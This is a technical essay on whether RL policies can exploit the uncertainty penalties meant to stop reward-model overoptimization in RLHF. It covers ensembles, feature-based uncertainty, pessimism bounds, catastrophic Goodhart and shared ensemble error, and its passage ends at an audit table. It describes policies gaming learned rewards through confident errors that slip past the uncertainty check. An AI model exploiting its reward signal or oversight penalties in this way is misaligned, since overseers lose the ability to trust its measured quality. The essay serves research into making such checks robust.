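# Can a policy exploit the uncertainty penalty meant to stop it from exploiting a learned reward?

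## Uncertainty penalties and the objection to them

An uncertainty penalty lowers a learned score where the score may be wrong. Its main use with language models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fitting a model to human preferences. In RLHF, a network learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and an optimizer then searches for answers that the network scores highly. Some of those answers score highly only because the network is wrong about them, and the penalty is meant to lower their scores. But the penalty depends on an estimate of where the network is wrong, and that estimate usually comes from the same data as the score. An optimizer strong enough to find errors in the score may also find errors that the estimate misses.

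### Learning a reward and optimizing it

Annotators in RLHF rarely say what an answer is worth. They see a prompt x and two responses, and they mark the better one. The reward model, written r̂, is a network that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties those numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

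Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The network is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a small "head". The head takes the model's internal representation of the text, a list of several thousand numbers called the last-layer features, and maps it to one number.

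The true reward, r*, is the quality people actually want. Nobody observes it directly, so experiments approximate it with human judgement, a checkable answer, or a larger "gold" reward model whose scores count as the truth.

The policy is the model that writes the responses, and there are two common ways to optimize it against r̂. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy as it is, draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest r̂. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in small steps, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. It normally maximizes

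E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and τ sets the strength of the second term. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away.

KL divergence and N both measure optimization pressure, meaning how far selection or training moves outputs from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is at most log N − (N−1)/N. Earlier papers treated that expression as the exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.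 For long texts, where any particular response is very improbable and N samples seldom repeat, the formula is nearly exact. It gives about 5.9 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000.

### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of how policies exploit reward models, an effect researchers had often seen before. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, because enough human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N with N up to 60,000, and tracked the gold model's score.

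The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the score from the small model kept climbing. Overoptimization is the name for this later stage, in which further optimization raises the learned score while the true reward stalls or falls. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. A curve of this form peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula from data up to N = 1,000, before they ran the experiment at 60,000, so the fit at the far end was a real prediction. Larger reward models and more preference data both lessened the decline.

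Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose r̂ equals the true reward plus independent noise, where the true reward is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or tightly bounded. Selecting for a high r̂ then selects partly for noise, so the true reward still rises, but more slowly than r̂. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

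More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises from about 2.5 to about 3.6 over that range.

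The KL penalty penalizes distance from the starting policy, whether the change made the answer better or worse. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, it worked much like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Ideally, a penalty would target the particular outputs where r̂ is unreliable.

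### The penalized score

An uncertainty estimate, u, is a computed number meant to say how far r̂ may be from r* on a given output. Subtracting it gives the penalized score:

S(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − λ · u(x, y).

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the uncertainty penalty. Best-of-N can pick the response with the highest S, or reinforcement learning can use S as its reward. If λu is always at least as large as r̂'s overestimate of the true reward, S never exceeds the true reward, so any output with a high S also has a high true reward.

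One family of estimates uses disagreement between reward models. An engineer trains several models on the same preferences, typically with different random seeds, and uses their average score as r̂ and the spread of their scores as u. Training on the same data should keep the scores close on familiar responses but let them differ on unfamiliar ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares penalizing this spread with using a plain average and with the harsher rule of taking the lowest score. Engineers usually tune λ, but the paper shows that they can instead derive it from the strength of the KL penalty if uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution and u is the variance of that distribution.

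The other family needs only one reward model and computes u from its last-layer features. A response gets a low u if its features resemble those of the training examples and a high u if they point in a direction that the training data rarely covered. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure this distance from the preference data, while *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures it from the starting policy's outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a closely related method in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a second, lightweight network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its prediction error as u because a large error means the response is probably unusual.

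Such penalties can work. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with checkable answers, Yu and colleagues found that best-of-N accuracy under the plain reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The objection to uncertainty penalties concerns what a stronger search would find.

### The objection

Write e for the amount by which the reward model overrates an output, so that r̂ = r* + e. The penalized score becomes

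S = r* + (e − λu).

Maximizing S raises this sum through whichever part is easier to raise. One way is to find better answers. Another is to find outputs with a large e and a small u. An output that the reward model overrates by more than the penalty takes off is a confident error, and it keeps part of its false advantage after the deduction. Three invented outputs show the effect:

| Output | True reward r* | Learned score r̂ | Estimate u | S at λ = 0.25 | S at λ = 1 |
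|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.075 | 1.0 |
| B, overrated, high u | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| C, overrated, low u | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.775 | 1.7 |

Without a penalty, B ranks first. At λ = 1 the penalty removes B, but then C, the worst of the three, ranks first. No larger λ will help, because A and C have the same u and so lose the same amount at every λ.

How much this matters depends on how rare outputs like C are. Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the starting policy is a confident error with a higher S than any sound answer. Best-of-100 then has about a 1% chance of including one, and best-of-10,000 has about a 63% chance. A good uncertainty estimate makes such outputs rarer, so a policy needs more optimization pressure to reach them. Reinforcement learning can shorten the search because, once it has found a few, it makes similar outputs more likely.

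If errors in u were unrelated to errors in r̂, few outputs would have both. The objection has force because there are reasons to expect them together. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, r̂ and u are both functions of the same feature vector, and the same preference data shape both. If the features don't capture a flaw in an output, the flaw can't change either number. (Their bound on the reward model's error assumes an infinitely wide network, which no real network is.) Members of an ensemble also share training data and often start from the same pretrained model. They can therefore make a shared error, where every member is wrong in the same direction, and the spread of their predictions doesn't reflect it.

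Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Ordinary overoptimization is an example where the measure is the learned reward r̂. Second-order Goodharting is overoptimization of the penalized score S, and it succeeds because the uncertainty estimate is too low where the reward model's estimate is too high.

### Telling it apart from a weak or noisy penalty

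A policy can also overoptimize despite a penalty for simpler reasons, such as λ being too small. At λ = 0.25, output B in the table beats A even though its u is twenty times as high, because the deduction is too small despite a correct uncertainty estimate. Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share in a weighted mix with the reward score. At a weight of 0.2, accuracy on GSM8K still fell from a peak of 79.5% to 72.5% at N = 512, hardly better than with no penalty. At 0.8, it fell only from 82.1% to 81.0%. When λ is too small, u rises on the policy's own outputs because the gain in r̂ exceeds the deduction, and a larger λ fixes the problem. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes exploitation that is similarly visible as high uncertainty. There, the policy maximizes the mean score of an ensemble and soon finds responses that some members overrate and others do not. Disagreement on those responses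 is high, so a penalty would lower their scores.

The other mundane reason is that the uncertainty estimate can be mostly noise. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five ensemble members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. A poor choice of features has a similar effect. When Yu and colleagues computed u from the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% at any weight. If u is unrelated to error, the policy exploits r̂ much as it would without the penalty.

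Noise is harder to rule out than a small λ because it can also leave u low on the policy's outputs. Maximizing S favors any output whose u is low by chance. Before optimization, one can test on ordinary responses whether u is higher where r̂ is further from the truth. A noisy estimate fails this test, whereas second-order Goodharting can occur even with an estimate that passes. With an ensemble, one can also train new members and rescore the policy's outputs. Values that were low by chance will tend to rise, while values that were low because of a shared error will stay low.

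Once those checks have ruled out noise, second-order Goodharting shows up during training as a rising S and a falling true reward, while u on the policy's own outputs stays about as low as it was on the starting policy's. All three must be measured on the policy's current outputs, because an estimate can stay accurate on a fixed test set that no longer resembles them. S and u follow the same pattern in a run that has gone well, so the true reward is needed to tell the two apart. It must come from people, a checkable answer or a gold model that played no part in the optimization.

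## When a penalty guarantees good results and when it fails

A short proof shows that maximizing the penalized score produces a good policy if the uncertainty estimate is large enough on every output. The proof also shows which step fails when the estimate is too small on some outputs, and why an optimizer is likely to favor those outputs.

### The guarantee

Write r*(π) for the average true reward of a policy's outputs, and S(π) for their average penalized score. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes S, and let π be any rival. Suppose the penalty covers the reward model's error on every output:

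|r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y)| ≤ λ · u(x, y).

Then

r*(π̂) ≥ S(π̂) ≥ S(π) ≥ r*(π) − 2λ · E[u under π].

The reasons are as follows:

- r*(π̂) ≥ S(π̂), because r̂ overrates no output by more than λu, so subtracting λu leaves a score no higher than the true reward.
- S(π̂) ≥ S(π), because π̂ maximizes S.
- S(π) ≥ r*(π) − 2λ · E[u under π], because r̂ may underrate the rival's outputs by up to λu, and the penalty then takes off another λu.

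So π̂'s true reward falls short of the rival's by at most twice the rival's average penalty. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty on π̂'s own outputs. If the starting policy has an average penalty of 0.1, optimization can lower true reward by at most 0.2, however far π̂ moves from that policy. If some much better policy also has low u on its outputs, π̂ must be nearly as good as that policy.

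The proof works as long as the bound on |r̂ − r*| holds after adding some constant to every score for a given prompt. The constant raises S(π̂) and S(π) equally, so it cancels. The proof can therefore apply to a reward model trained on comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores.

To see what happens when the bound fails, define the residual as the part of the reward model's overestimate that the penalty does not remove:

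ε = r̂ − r* − λu.

The penalized score is then exactly r* + ε, and a confident error is an output with ε above zero. If π̂ produces enough of these, the step r*(π̂) ≥ S(π̂) fails. The other two steps can still hold, which leaves

r*(π̂) ≥ r*(π) − 2λ · E[u under π] − E[ε under π̂].

The new term is the average residual on π̂'s own outputs. The bound can also fail in the other direction, when r̂ underrates a good output by more than λu. This does less harm, because optimization may miss that output but doesn't push the policy toward more like it.

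The three invented outputs from the previous section show when the guarantee holds and when it fails. At λ = 1, the residuals of A, B and C are 0, −0.2 and 1.6. If only A and B were available, the guaranteed minimum true reward would be 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the optimizer would pick A, whose true reward is 1.0. Once C is available, the optimizer picks C, whose true reward is 0.1. Raising λ to 17 makes the bound true again, because C's penalty then equals its error of 1.7, but it doesn't improve the choice. C still has the highest S, and the guaranteed minimum is now only 1.0 − 3.4 = −2.4.

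### Where the bound has to hold

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version of this result for decisions that unfold over many steps. They study offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn a policy from a fixed dataset without trying anything new. Their algorithm estimates the value of taking each action in each state and subtracts a penalty, Γ, from the estimate. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error, the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

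2 · Σ E[Γ under the optimal policy],

where the sum runs over the steps. This is the bound 2λ · E[u under π] again, with the optimal policy as the rival. (MOPO, a method for offline model-based reinforcement learning, depends on a similar condition.)

Jin and colleagues require Γ to cover the error for all states, actions and steps at once. They let this condition fail with a small probability, at most ξ, taken over the datasets that might have been collected, not over the actions within one dataset.

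Ordinary calibration tests check a weaker condition, that the error lies within λu on most of the starting policy's outputs. Passing such a test shows that the penalty is reliable for a typical output, but the optimizer doesn't return a typical output. If the bound fails on a fraction δ of candidates, best-of-N will probably encounter a failure by the time N reaches 1/δ, and it often selects a confident error when one appears. If the bound holds on 99% of outputs, 1/δ is only 100. Average calibration therefore gives useful protection while N is well below 1/δ, and little beyond that.

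Statisticians call this problem the winner's curse. Andrews and Kitagawa point out that conventional confidence intervals are unreliable for an option chosen because it looked best, and they construct intervals that remain valid given that choice. Their approach needs a statistical model of the errors, which is hard to justify for a neural reward model far from its training data.

Strictly, the proof needs the bound only on the outputs of π̂ and of the rival. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) applies a similarly narrow requirement to a system that chooses reasoning steps by a learned score. The system's uncertainty radius has to cover the error only on states the policy can reach. The paper cautions that its calibration measure doesn't establish even this for one type of action, because the measure compares the score with whether the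 continuation succeeded rather than with the quantity in the proof. The narrower requirement is also circular, because nobody knows which outputs π̂ will produce until the optimization is finished, and any change to u changes π̂. Requiring the bound everywhere avoids this problem.

Such a bound is provable when the form of the unknown function is known. Jin and colleagues do it for environments where rewards and transitions are exactly linear in a known feature vector φ. Their penalty is

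Γ = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where the matrix Λ summarizes how often the data cover each direction in feature space, and β is a constant that the theory supplies. Γ is small for familiar directions and large for rare ones, much like the feature-based estimates for language reward models. If the dataset covers the optimal policy well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded trajectories. Jin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better in this setting.

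Some results apply more directly to language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a lower confidence bound on the reward from the statistical error in the reward model's parameters. When best-of-N selects by this bound, its shortfall decreases as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. But this error is defined only if some setting of the parameters is correct, and the bound is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the data grow. Yu and colleagues prove that when the true reward is linear and several other conditions hold, their penalty improves on plain best-of-N by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(log N). They describe these assumptions as somewhat strong and offer the theorem as a proof of concept.

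These proofs generally don't cover neural networks. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), which concerns learned models of an environment, assumes that the true dynamics lie within a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. Earlier work proved this for functions of limited complexity in a class fixed in advance by a known kernel (a formula for how similar two inputs are). For neural networks, the only support the paper cites is a method of recalibrating one-step-ahead predictions. Recalibration adjusts the stated uncertainty to match observed errors. This corrects it on average over the available data but can leave individual estimates badly wrong.

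### Why optimization selects for the residual

Even when the residual averages zero, an optimizer choosing among many outputs will tend to pick ones whose reward is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is usually high partly because the option is good and partly because its error is positive.

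In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. With 30 such options, it would be about 2.0. Differences between the options' true values reduce the effect, though less than the original paper reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the 2007 correction raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

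Jin and colleagues identify the same effect in offline reinforcement learning and call it spurious correlation. Suppose every action is worth zero, and the dataset records one action 100 times and another once. If a single observation has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1 for the first action and 1 for the second. A policy that chooses the action with the highest average will tend to choose rarely tried actions because their errors are larger. The penalty Γ corrects for this by subtracting more from the estimated values of actions with less data.

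Maximizing r̂ selects for the full error r̂ − r*, while maximizing S selects for whatever error the penalty leaves behind. Suppose that r* and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances v and w. Among outputs with a penalized score of s, the average residual is

E[ε | S = s] = s · w/(v + w).

If the reward model's errors vary as much as the true reward, half of any gain in an unpenalized score is illusory. If a penalty halves the standard deviation of the remaining error, the optimizer still selects for errors, but the illusory share falls to 20%.

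The true reward still rises under selection in this normal case, as it does with random error in r̂, so the optimizer's curse alone cannot explain a decline. The true reward can decline only if the residual has a heavy tail or a particular relation to the true reward.

### When the harm has a limit

If no output has a residual above b, then E[ε under π̂] is at most b, and the guarantee weakens by at most b. Without such a bound, the result depends on how quickly large residuals become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked this out for a learned reward equal to the true reward plus an error. Their theorems also apply to S = r* + ε, with the residual in place of the error.

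A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. If the residual is light-tailed, a policy that stays within a given KL divergence of the starting policy can gain only a limited amount from it. For a normal residual with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ · √(2 · KL). Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9, which gives a limit of about 3.4σ.

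With a heavy tail there is no such limit. Suppose the starting policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points on average at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. It could gain the same 10 points at a divergence of about 0.0003 if 0.001% of its outputs scored above a million. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

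Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, where the average score can grow without limit while the true reward stays where it began. The policy barely changes at such a small divergence, so if the true reward is light-tailed, it can hardly rise or fall. Other policies also have high scores, and Kwa and colleagues note that actual training may find those.

An uncertainty penalty can thin a heavy tail only if u grows with the largest errors. If u has an upper limit, subtracting it leaves the tail of S as heavy as that of r̂.

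Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores on text generated by a chat model were approximately normal, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These models' scores therefore look light-tailed, although a stronger search might find a sequence that is easier to exploit.

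Light tails are not sufficient, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit under increasing optimization if the error is light-tailed and also independent of the true reward. Their counterexample drops independence. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except on mediocre outputs, with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent output with none. As the threshold for selection rises, nearly all the selected outputs are mediocre. (The paper gives the limit of their average true reward as 0. It should be 1, because outputs at the top of the mediocre range need the least error, but the conclusion is the same.)

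Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. A penalized score could fail in a similar way if large residuals occur mainly on poor outputs.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, a fraction δ of candidates are confident errors, with a penalized score of 6 and a true reward of 0. The other candidates have a penalized score equal to their true reward, which follows a standard normal distribution.

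An ordinary candidate scores above 6 only about once in a billion draws, so one confident error among the N candidates almost always wins. The expected true reward is therefore very close to

(1 − δ)^N · m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The maximum rises slowly with N, while the chance of avoiding every error falls exponentially. Without a penalty, let δ be 1%. Now suppose a penalty removes 99% of the errors and leaves ordinary candidates alone, so that δ falls to 0.01%.

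| N | No errors | No penalty (δ = 1%) | With penalty (δ = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.92 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.00 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the penalty, the true reward peaks at about 1.5 with N between 20 and 30, and returns to its starting level by N = 1,000. With the penalty, it peaks at about 2.9 near N = 1,000, but the remaining errors halve it by N = 10,000 and eliminate the gain by N = 100,000. Anyone who tested this penalty only up to N = 1,000 would see steady improvement and might conclude that it had solved the problem.

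The penalty delays the decline by a predictable amount. Removing 99% of the errors raises 1/δ from N = 100 to N = 10,000. KL divergence grows roughly as log N, so this hundredfold increase adds only about 4.6 nats.

Reinforcement learning does worse on the same numbers. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also responds to their size. Its ideal solution multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(S/τ), which strongly favors a score of 6. The highest true reward that any τ can give is about 0.46 without the uncertainty penalty and 1.2 with it. The uncertainty penalty still more than doubles this peak, but weakening the KL penalty past the peak still lowers the true reward.

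The outcome in this example also depends on the tails of the score distributions. Every confident error scores exactly 6, while the true reward has no upper limit. With several billion samples, some ordinary candidates would score above 6, and selection would start to find good outputs again. If errors could reach any score, and high-scoring errors stayed more common than equally high-scoring good outputs, selection would not recover however many samples were drawn.

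### Deriving the penalty from a distribution over rewards

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is Bayesian. The decision maker combines each estimate with prior knowledge about how good the options are likely to be and how accurate the estimates are. If that knowledge is right, the adjusted estimate is correct on average, even for the option that ranks highest, but errors in it can leave that option overestimated.

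The same is true of the penalties that Hahami and colleagues derive for language reward models. They replace the single score r̂ with a probability distribution p over the rewards that an output might deserve. Then they imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays a cost proportional to the KL divergence of Q from p. An output's effective reward is the lowest total of average reward and cost that the adversary can achieve. With τ as the price of divergence, it equals

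r̃ = −τ · log E[e^(−r/τ)],

where r is drawn from p. Hahami and colleagues set this price equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, a choice they make for simplicity. The two coefficients play different roles and could have different values.

The three ensemble rules described earlier follow from this formula. When τ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and r̃ is the plain average. When τ is close to zero, the adversary is almost unrestricted, and r̃ is the lowest score in the ensemble. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ = μ − σ²/(2τ), so the coefficient λ on the variance is 1/(2τ).

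Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2, and the other two score it at 0. The average is 1.6. At τ = 1, the exact formula gives 1.18 and the normal approximation gives 1.28. At τ = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the approximation gives −1.6, well below any score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues warn that the approximation is too pessimistic at small τ. They still recommend it as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate much about the distribution beyond its mean and variance.

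If all ten models had given the response a score of 2, its effective reward would be 2 at every value of τ, whatever the response was really worth. The adversary can only shift probability toward low rewards that p already includes. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the effective reward is "only as informative as the posterior", meaning the distribution p.

The formula makes this dependence precise. If p gives probability q to rewards at or below the true one, then

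r̃ ≤ r* + τ · log(1/q).

If at least one member of a five-member ensemble doesn't overrate the output, q is at least 1/5, and the effective reward exceeds the true reward by at most 1.6τ. If all five overrate it, q is zero and the formula doesn't protect against this. The theory gives the right penalty for a given p, but whether p includes the truth depends on how the ensemble members' errors are related.

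Hahami and colleagues identify other ways for p to be wrong. Standard reward-model training records only which response won, so it treats 51% and 99% preferences alike, which degrades calibration. They suggest training on graded preferences with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. They also note that a hand-tuned λ may have been compensating for poor calibration. An engineer who takes λ from the theory loses that compensation, so the spread of p has to be right. For a heavy-tailed p, which makes estimates of the exponential average unstable, they recommend basing the penalty on the distribution's lower quantiles instead.

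## What ensembles and feature distances cannot detect

The spread of an ensemble's scores includes the true reward only if the members make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates the errors that this spread measures from the ones it misses. Uncertainty estimates based on a single model's features respond only to differences that the features record.

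### Shared and individual error

Suppose J reward models score the same response. Split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part dⱼ of its own:

r̂ⱼ = r* + c + dⱼ.

Assume that the parts are independent of one another and average zero over the candidate responses to a prompt. The ensemble's mean score then contains all of c, because the average of J copies of a number is that number. The individual parts partly cancel. Now let D, the disagreement, be the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. It contains none of c, which drops out when the mean is subtracted. Therefore

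Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(d)/J,

E[D] = Var(d) · (J − 1)/J.

If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, then Var(c) = ρσ² and Var(d) = (1 − ρ)σ², which gives

Var(mean error) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

E[D] = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With four members and σ² = 1, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Shared part of that variance |
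|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 94% |

The members of the more correlated ensemble disagree a quarter as much, but the error of their mean has more than twice the variance. Disagreement and this variance always add up to σ². An engineer who compared two ensembles of equally accurate members and trusted the one with less disagreement would therefore pick the worse one.

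Adding members cannot reduce the variance of the mean error below ρσ². Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.8, four members are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones, and the effective number never exceeds 1.25, however many members are added.

An uncertainty penalty instead has to compare responses within one ensemble. In the model, if the errors are normally distributed with the same variances on every response, the disagreement D is statistically independent of the mean error, just as the variance of a normal sample is independent of its average. Subtracting D would then only add noise.

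So the penalty can help only if the variances differ between responses and shared errors tend to be large where individual errors are large. That is plausible for unfamiliar responses, where both kinds of error can grow, but less plausible for a response that exploits a misleading pattern in the training data. If every member has learned to reward length, for instance, a padded answer can have a large c and a small d.

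Disagreement can also be high for a reason unrelated to selection. Preference data determine only the differences between scores, so two members could rank every response identically and still give scores 3 points apart. Afrin and Shihab show that these offsets raise the expected disagreement, even when the members' scores share a common scale overall.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

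More scores, or a cleverer statistic, might seem enough to estimate c. Afrin and Shihab prove that they are not. Write eⱼ for member j's whole error, c + dⱼ, and take any function h of the prompt and response. Imagine a second world in which the true reward is higher by h and every member's error is lower by h. Each score in that world is

(r* + h) + (eⱼ − h) = r* + eⱼ = r̂ⱼ.

All the scores are the same in both worlds, and so are their mean, their minimum, their spread and anything else that one can compute from them. Yet the mean error differs by h. (Afrin and Shihab also require h to average zero over the candidates, which only keeps the errors centered.)

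If five reward models all give an answer a score of 3, its true reward may be 3, or it may be 0 and all five models overrate it by 3. Telling the two cases apart requires either an outside measurement of the true reward or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, a method that Afrin and Shihab include in their experiments, assumes that the scores are a mixture of quality and shared confounding factors. It can recover quality only if that assumption is right.

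An outside measurement has its own errors. Researchers often use a held-out reward model as the reference, or "anchor", and subtract its score from each member's score to estimate that member's error. If the anchor's noise has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors, it raises the estimated variance of the ensemble's mean error by τ² but doesn't change the members' disagreement, so it looks exactly like shared error. An anchor that shares the ensemble's mistakes instead makes the shared error look smaller than it is.

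If two anchors have unrelated errors, we can cancel their noise by estimating the members' errors against each anchor and taking the covariance between the two sets of estimates. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and anchor noise of variance 1, the estimated variance was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two. Real anchors are harder to trust. Afrin and Shihab found that scores from two reward models of different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

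### How selection amplifies the mean error

Suppose best-of-N uses the ensemble's mean score. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the expected overestimate of the selected response is at most

√(2v · log N),

and that its true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount on average. Their condition is that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The number v limits the tails of the mean error, and for normal errors it equals the variance calculated above.

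The first bound holds because the selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, and the largest of N errors averages at most √(2v · log N). The second holds because the selected response scored at least as high as the one with the highest true reward, so its true reward falls short by at most the difference between their errors. That difference is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the batch.

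At σ² = 1 and N = 1,000, the bound on the overestimate is 3.7 for a single reward model, 3.4 for an ensemble of four with ρ = 0.8 and 2.4 for an ensemble of four with ρ = 0.2. The difference looks larger when measured in samples. The bound reaches 3.7 at N of about 3,400 for the highly correlated ensemble and about 32 million for the less correlated one. Low correlation can therefore protect a great deal against best-of-N, provided that the tails are light.

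A penalty never raises a score, so the same limit applies to the overestimate in S. But the calculation gives no reason to expect that penalizing disagreement will reduce c, and selecting for high S still favors responses with high c.

Estimating the covariance of the errors doesn't establish the condition on their tails, because the sample may miss a few responses with very large errors, which a search would tend to select. The basic result also assumes that the candidates come from a fixed distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the mean error of each new candidate still averages zero and has light tails, given all earlier candidates and scores. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this, because once a policy has learned to produce more of the overrated responses it found, the average error on its outputs is above zero. Afrin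 and Shihab say that their result does not cover this kind of policy training.

They also simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of J, ρ and N. The average overestimate never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of true reward never exceeded 12% of its bound, so the bounds are loose even when their assumptions hold exactly. Because the simulated data came from the theory's model, the simulation tests the algebra and the code but not whether real reward models behave this way.

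### An audit of five judges

Afrin and Shihab then tested five real reward models, which they call judges: three versions of one DeBERTa model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A very small language model, with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems. Afrin and Shihab fitted and calibrated the methods on 200 of the problems and tested them on the other 120. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct.

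The paper compared six ways to pick one answer from the 32. One used an uncertainty penalty of λ times the square root of D, with λ chosen on the calibration data. Another weighted the judges to minimize the estimated variance of their combined error.

| Selection rule | Share correct | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.075 | 9 |
| CARE | 0.092 | 11 |
| Plain mean | 0.100 | 12 |
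| Uncertainty penalty | 0.108 | 13 |
| Minimum score | 0.108 | 13 |
| Covariance weights | 0.108 | 13 |

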